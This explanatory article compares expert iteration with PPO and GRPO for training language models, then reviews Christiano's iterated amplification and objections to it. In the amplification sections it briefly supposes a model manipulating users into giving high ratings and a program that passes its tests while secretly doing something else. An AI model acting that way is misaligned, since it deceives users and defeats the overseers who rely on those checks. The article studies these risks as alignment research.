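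### How PPO and GRPO differ from the loop

These methods all sample answers and then change their probabilities. In expert iteration a correct answer gets a weight of 1 in training and a wrong one gets 0, so wrong answers have no effect. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples n answers to the same question, gives each a reward r, and computes the weight of answer i as

Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ) ) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

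Training makes answers with positive weights more likely and answers with negative weights less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If seven are correct, each gets 0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, the group has no effect on training. Like expert iteration, GRPO therefore learns nothing from a problem that the model never solves.

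PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network to predict the reward, and weights each token by how far the actual reward was above or below the prediction. Like RAFT++, PPO and GRPO limit how much an update can change a token's probability.

PPO and GRPO keep sampling from the latest version of the policy, while expert iteration collects a large batch from one version and trains on it for a whole round. Singh and colleagues chose the batch approach because constantly resampling from a very large model takes a lot of compute.

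The two families overlap. Zelikman and colleagues describe STaR as an approximation to policy-gradient training, with a reward of 1 or 0 and several training steps on each batch. Developers also combine the two methods. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO, had it generate answers, and fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples that included the best of these answers and other data. DeepSeek then ran a second stage of reinforcement learning.

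### Four comparisons

Havrilla and colleagues compared expert iteration with PPO on GSM8K, using Llama-2 models that they had first fine-tuned on human solutions. In each round of expert iteration, the model wrote 96 solutions per question and training restarted from the base model. With expert iteration, the 7-billion-parameter model reached about 48% and stopped improving after two rounds, while the best version of PPO reached 46%. Expert iteration used about ten times as many samples, but both methods took about a day to train. Without the initial fine-tuning, PPO scored 32% on GSM8K and expert iteration scored 31%, but on SVAMP, another set of math word problems, expert iteration scored 58% and PPO scored 44%.

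Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 860,000 math problems and tuned every method separately. In each iteration, RAFT and GRPO drew four answers to each of 1,024 problems from the current model. The average score on three benchmarks rose from 23.6% to

- 52.3% with RAFT;
- 52.5% with PPO;
- 56.1% with RAFT++;
- 56.3% with GRPO.

On a smaller Llama model, GRPO's lead over RAFT++ was 0.8 points.

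Zhao and colleagues found a much larger gap on models of only 150 million parameters. One model reached 60% on GSM8K with PPO but stayed below 45% after three rounds of expert iteration, with 64 samples per problem and a restart each round. Expert iteration consistently trailed PPO in their experiments.

Chaudhry tested whether RFT could match GRPO when both trained on the same problems. In each problem, the model had to apply a series of operations to a range of integers, for example keeping the even numbers, squaring them and reporting the median. The main comparison used 73 problems that the untrained model, Qwen3-4B-Base, solved on some attempts but not all. RFT sampled 192 answers per problem from the untrained model in a single round, while GRPO kept sampling from the model as it was updated over 300 steps.

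GRPO scored 77.8% on new problems, while RFT scored 66.9%, no better than the untrained model's 67.3%. Three rounds of RFT, each sampling from the latest model, reached 70.1%, which closed about 30% of the gap between RFT and GRPO. GRPO drew more samples in this comparison, but it also led by 8.4 and 9.2 points on two other problem sets where both methods drew the same number of samples. Most of GRPO's improvement was on hard problems, where it scored 52.7% and the untrained model scored 29.0%.

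The experiment covers one family of synthetic problems and one 4-billion-parameter model, with three runs per method. Running the same model on a different machine changed its score by up to 2.3 points, which makes the 3.2-point gain from extra rounds uncertain but is too small to explain the 10.9-point gap.

| Comparison | Expert iteration | Policy gradient | When expert iteration drew new samples | Where each round started |
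|---|---|---|---|---|
| Havrilla and colleagues, 7B model | 48% | 46% (PPO) | Each of two rounds | Base model |
| Xiong and colleagues, 7B model | 56.1% (RAFT++) | 56.3% (GRPO) | Every iteration | Current model |
| Zhao and colleagues, 150M model | Under 45% | 60% (PPO) | Each of three rounds | Base model |
| Chaudhry, 4B model | 70.1% | 77.8% (GRPO) | Each of three rounds | Previous round's model |

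### Why the results differ

How often the model draws new samples probably matters a great deal. RAFT++ draws them in every iteration, as GRPO does, and the two performed almost equally well. In Chaudhry's experiment, RFT drew them once and fell far behind. Chaudhry did not test a version of RFT that resamples at every step, which would be the most direct check.

Learning from failures seems to matter less than people often assume, since RAFT++ nearly matched GRPO without it. Training on some failures even does harm. Xiong and colleagues gave wrong answers a reward of −1, so when every answer to a problem was wrong, REINFORCE made them all less likely without any indication of what would be better. Dropping those problems improved REINFORCE more than any other single change. GRPO ignores such problems automatically, and Xiong and colleagues attribute most of its advantage over REINFORCE to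 this. Failures do appear to help keep answers varied, which would explain why GRPO overtook RAFT++ late in training.

Havrilla and colleagues found restarts crucial for the best results. Zhao and colleagues suspect that restarts held expert iteration back, but they did not test training without them.

Tuning and data also differed. Chaudhry tried nine configurations for RFT on each set of problems and only one for GRPO, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain why RFT lost. However, RFT made several passes over the answers to at most 100 problems, which carries a greater risk of overfitting than training on 860,000. Chaudhry also set no cap on solutions per problem, which may have held RFT back on hard problems. In Havrilla and colleagues' study, PPO needed several adjustments to train stably, and better tuning might have closed the two-point gap.

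All four comparisons concern problems with known answers. Havrilla and colleagues note that earlier studies found that PPO did better when the reward came from a learned model of human preferences. A likely reason is that PPO penalizes drift from the original model, which makes errors in the reward harder to exploit.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Both kinds of training can raise accuracy without enlarging the set of problems a model can solve. In Chaudhry's experiment, GRPO raised accuracy on a single sampled answer from 42.5% to between 70% and 77%. With 64 attempts at each of 100 problems, however, the untrained model solved 98.0%, the GRPO models solved 95.7% to 96.7%, and no RFT model solved more than 98.0%. GRPO had made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. But the untrained model's 98.0% left almost no room for improvement, so this test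 could hardly have detected a new ability.

Zhao and colleagues got mixed results with PPO. Pass@64 on GSM8K fell slightly when they trained a 150-million-parameter model. Their 1-billion-parameter models, trained on the same grade-school problems, improved their pass@64 on AIME, a much harder competition where there was plenty of room to improve.

Pass@k alone cannot show whether training gave a model a new ability, because the result depends on k. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, 64 samples have only a 6% chance of including a solution. Training that makes the solution common would then seem to add a new ability, although the model could produce the solution before training.

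The strongest evidence that expert iteration extends the range of problems a model can solve comes from theorem proving. In the experiment with generated inequalities, only the retrained prover solved any at the hardest level. Far more search without retraining might also have found those proofs, but retraining on easier problems made it possible to find them with a practical amount of search.

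## How does expert iteration relate to Christiano's iterated amplification?

Iterated amplification alternates the same two steps as expert iteration, but the expert is a person assisted by copies of the model rather than a tree search. The person splits a hard question into easier ones, the copies answer those, and a new model learns to give the combined answer directly. Paul Christiano proposed the method for training AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge. He hoped that each round would make the model more capable without changing what it is trying to do. Models trained this way have learned to solve small algorithmic problems, but those experiments did not test whether the method would preserve a powerful system's aims.

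### Training on tasks that people cannot judge

Training needs a signal that separates good answers from bad ones. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can check whether a photograph shows a cat. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives two examples of tasks too complicated for a person to perform or judge: designing a transit system and managing the security of a large computer network.

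Developers training a model to design transit systems could wait to see how each system turns out, but *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) puts the delay at ten years for each data point. They could instead reward something easier to measure, such as user satisfaction. A capable model might then learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. Imitating human experts reduces this danger but leaves the model with roughly human abilities. Christiano wanted a method for training a model that exceeds human ability and is still aligned, by which he means that it tries to do what its user wants, even if it sometimes makes mistakes.

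### One question over two rounds

Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a transit system. Suppose the current model can answer narrow questions, such as what a design would cost to build, but cannot compare whole designs.

In the amplification step of the first round, the person asks which design costs less over 30 years. One copy of the model estimates construction at $3 billion for design A and $4 billion for design B. Another copy estimates maintenance at $2 billion for A and $0.5 billion for B. The person adds these up to get $5 billion for A and $4.5 billion for B, and answers B. They answer many other questions about cost, ridership and risk the same way. In the distillation step, a new model trains on the questions and the final answers, and learns to compare total costs directly.

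In the second round, the person considers which design is better overall. The person uses copies of the new model to find that B costs $0.5 billion less, A would carry 20,000 more passengers a day, and neither has a serious risk. The person decides that the extra passengers are worth the money and answers A. The next model trains on many answers like this one, so it also learns how the person weighs money against service.

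The training data omit the intermediate steps, so each new model can learn its own method of reaching the answer. If every question splits into three, an answer after two rounds replaces nine narrow answers, and an answer after ten rounds replaces about 59,000. Christiano and colleagues say that, if all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the person.

### AlphaGo Zero as an example

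In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano (2017) called the program a proof of concept for iterated amplification. In his reading, the network is the fast agent, MCTS is the amplifier, and training the network to predict the move that the search chooses is distillation. Expert iteration with language models has the same parts.

| Role | AlphaGo Zero | Sample-filter-fine-tune loop | Iterated amplification |
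|---|---|---|---|
| Apprentice | Policy and value network | Language model | Question-answering model |
| Expert | MCTS guided by the network | Repeated sampling and a verifier | A person and copies of the model |
| What the apprentice learns from | The search's visits and the game's winner | Answers the verifier accepts | The combined answers |
| What defines success | The rules of Go | The verifier | How the person splits questions and combines answers |

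A reader later objected on the forum LessWrong that the post misdescribes AlphaGo Zero. The post includes "a rollout to see who wins" in the amplifier, but AlphaGo Zero's search uses value estimates instead of playing games out to the end. The reader also thought the post wrongly implied that the networks were trained before the search began. The reader is right about rollouts, but this doesn't weaken the analogy, which only requires a search that improves on the network.

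Christiano also describes the loop as converging on a policy that amplification can no longer improve. AlphaGo Zero stopped well short of that point, when search was still far stronger than the network alone. Toby Ord (2025), in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, explains that the network could no longer get much better at predicting the search's moves.

### What counts as success

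Christiano and colleagues identify the key difference from expert iteration as iterated amplification's lack of an external objective. In expert iteration, the rules of Hex or Go determine who won, and a verifier determines which of a language model's answers are correct. In iterated amplification, what counts as a good answer depends on how a person divides the question and weighs the replies. OpenAI describes expert iteration as reinforcing an existing training signal and iterated amplification as building one from scratch.

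This allows iterated amplification to tackle questions with no answer key, but it also removes a safeguard. Even two players moving at random will finish a game of Go, and the result is a fact the network can learn from. If a person splits a question badly, no such result reveals the mistake. In the comments on the 2019 repost of *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the reason for running experiments.

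### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the person. In one task, the model received a table showing where each of up to 64 items moves, and had to predict an item's position after up to 63 moves. To find the position after 40 moves, the program queried the model for the position after 20, then for the position 20 moves on from there. The program could look up single moves, but the model never received a correct answer for 40. Another task was to find the shortest path between two points in a network.

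The model began by answering at random, so at first the program could answer only the simplest questions, such as those about two or three moves, which need no help from the model. Once the model had learned these, the program could answer slightly harder ones, and so on. To reduce the number of calls to the program, the team trained a second network to imitate how the program split questions and combined answers, and used that network to help produce the training data.

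Iterated amplification learned all five tasks almost as quickly as supervised learning from the correct answers, although it needed about twice as much computation per question. It made between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program per task, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. That difference would matter a great deal if a person had to supply the answers.

The results show that the loop can be stable without an external reward, at least when every question is split correctly. They don't show whether people can split complicated real-world questions, because no people took part. The training questions also covered all the subquestions that came up, and developers would have to ensure this in a real project. The experiments could not test alignment, because they measured only whether answers were correct.

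### The argument that alignment survives

The case for safety works by induction. It starts with a model that is aligned, perhaps because it closely imitates a trustworthy person, and relies on two premises:

- Amplification preserves alignment. A person directing aligned copies forms a more capable system that still tries to do what the person wants.
- Distillation preserves alignment. A model trained to imitate this system acquires its abilities without acquiring different aims.

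If both premises hold in every round, every later model is aligned too, however capable it becomes.

Not every amplifier would satisfy the first premise. Christiano wrote that using MCTS to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment. A commenter explained that a powerful search for the best way to achieve an imperfectly specified goal can lead to bad results. Christiano hoped that letting a nearly aligned model think for longer would instead make it smarter and more aligned.

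### Objections to amplification

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. For example, a large number of well-meaning clerks, each following simple rules for passing on symbols, could together run a computer program that none of them understands. Their good intentions would have no influence on what the program did.

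Christiano agreed that aligned agents can produce an unaligned whole, but replied that misalignment comes from specific optimization pressures. He therefore wants to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. This answers the objection only if such a way of combining them exists and works well enough to solve hard problems.

Yudkowsky doubted that agents that each work for one day, and start out knowing only arithmetic, could together invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that takes real knowledge of calculus to understand. Some tasks may need one mind to grasp the whole problem. Christiano expected that even people with little time would eventually reach good enough answers, and suggested testing the disagreement on simpler tasks. Christiano and colleagues add that the teamwork doesn't have to be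 efficient, because if ten copies of the model do 10% better than one, the model can still learn from them.

However, a small gain in one round doesn't guarantee further gains. Yudkowsky imagined a Go network that plays better when it runs for longer, but only up to a point. Training a new network to imitate the longer runs would not get past that point because, unlike ExIt, this training would have no game results to reveal what the network was missing.

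Errors may also compound. If each round has a 99.9% chance of preserving alignment, the chance that alignment survives 1,000 rounds is 37%. Taking fewer, larger steps would help, but a model is harder to oversee when it is much more capable than its predecessor. The 2018 experiments showed a mild form of compounding in ordinary accuracy. The amplified system did slightly worse on each level of questions than the model did on the level below, because it needed several correct subanswers at once.

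As a remedy, Christiano proposes having several copies answer each subquestion and comparing the results. Suppose a task needs 100 correct subanswers and each copy is wrong 1% of the time. With one copy per subquestion, the task fails 63% of the time. If three copies vote and their errors are independent, it fails about 3% of the time. But copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, which voting doesn't correct.

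### Objections to distillation

Ofer argued in a comment on the 2019 repost that ordinary supervised learning is not a safe distillation step, and that making it safe may be the hardest part of the approach. A new model can match the expert's answers in training and still behave differently elsewhere.

Yudkowsky gave an example of hidden behavior that imitation might fail to exclude. It is easy to test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to test that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending phone signals. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would contain no such extras, and he found this the most promising part of the proposal. However, he thought perfectly imitating a person is harder than outperforming one, and would require an AI so powerful that it would itself be dangerous.

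Christiano agreed that perfect imitation is unrealistic, and planned to rely on two other safeguards. The amplified system, being smarter than the model in training, would examine that model's workings for harmful side effects. Developers would also search for situations in which the model might behave badly. He thought both would be hard, and said he would largely lose hope in his approach if either proved impossible.

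Even if the distillation step is safe, developing an AI this way might take too long to be competitive. Ofer guessed that there was only a 5% chance that developing an aligned general AI with supervised distillation would take at most twice as long as developing a general AI without the safety requirement. In 2017 Christiano had guessed that there was perhaps a 50% chance that his basic strategy could eventually train safe, state-of-the-art reinforcement-learning agents.

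### What language-model loops inherit

The sample-filter-fine-tune loop still alternates between producing better outputs and training on them, but it drops the person who splits the questions, on whom Christiano's argument for alignment depends. Oversight is then only as good as the verifier. If the unit tests only check that a program solves the cube, Yudkowsky's program with the hidden phone signals passes and becomes training data. Flawed reasoning that reaches the correct answer gets through for the same reason.

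Ord credits AlphaGo Zero, Anthony and colleagues, and Christiano with discovering the same process, and suggests applying it to general language models. Developers would let a model reason at length, train a new model to give the resulting answers without the reasoning, and repeat. He thinks this could lead to rapid self-improvement, but says the gains may soon level off or each round may take too long.

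*AI 2027* (2025), a forecast written as a story, uses the name "iterated distillation and amplification" for a method of increasing capabilities. In the story, a company amplifies its model by letting it think longer, use tools and consult other AIs, and then distills the results with policy-gradient training. The forecast says early versions have worked for years on math and coding problems, where answers are easy to check. The company extends the method to other work once its models become good enough at judging quality. As in Christiano's proposal, no external check then defines success, but a model judges the work instead of a person.

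The original meaning is also still in use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) presents iterated amplification as a form of scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. But in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) say they know of no state-of-the-art system trained with it, which they attribute to the cost of having a person split every task. They also point out that the method assumes a model learns its abilities and its aims together, whereas today's language models acquire most of their abilities in pretraining, before alignment training begins. They still consider it among the most promising approaches in theory, but think it may need to be redesigned to cost less.
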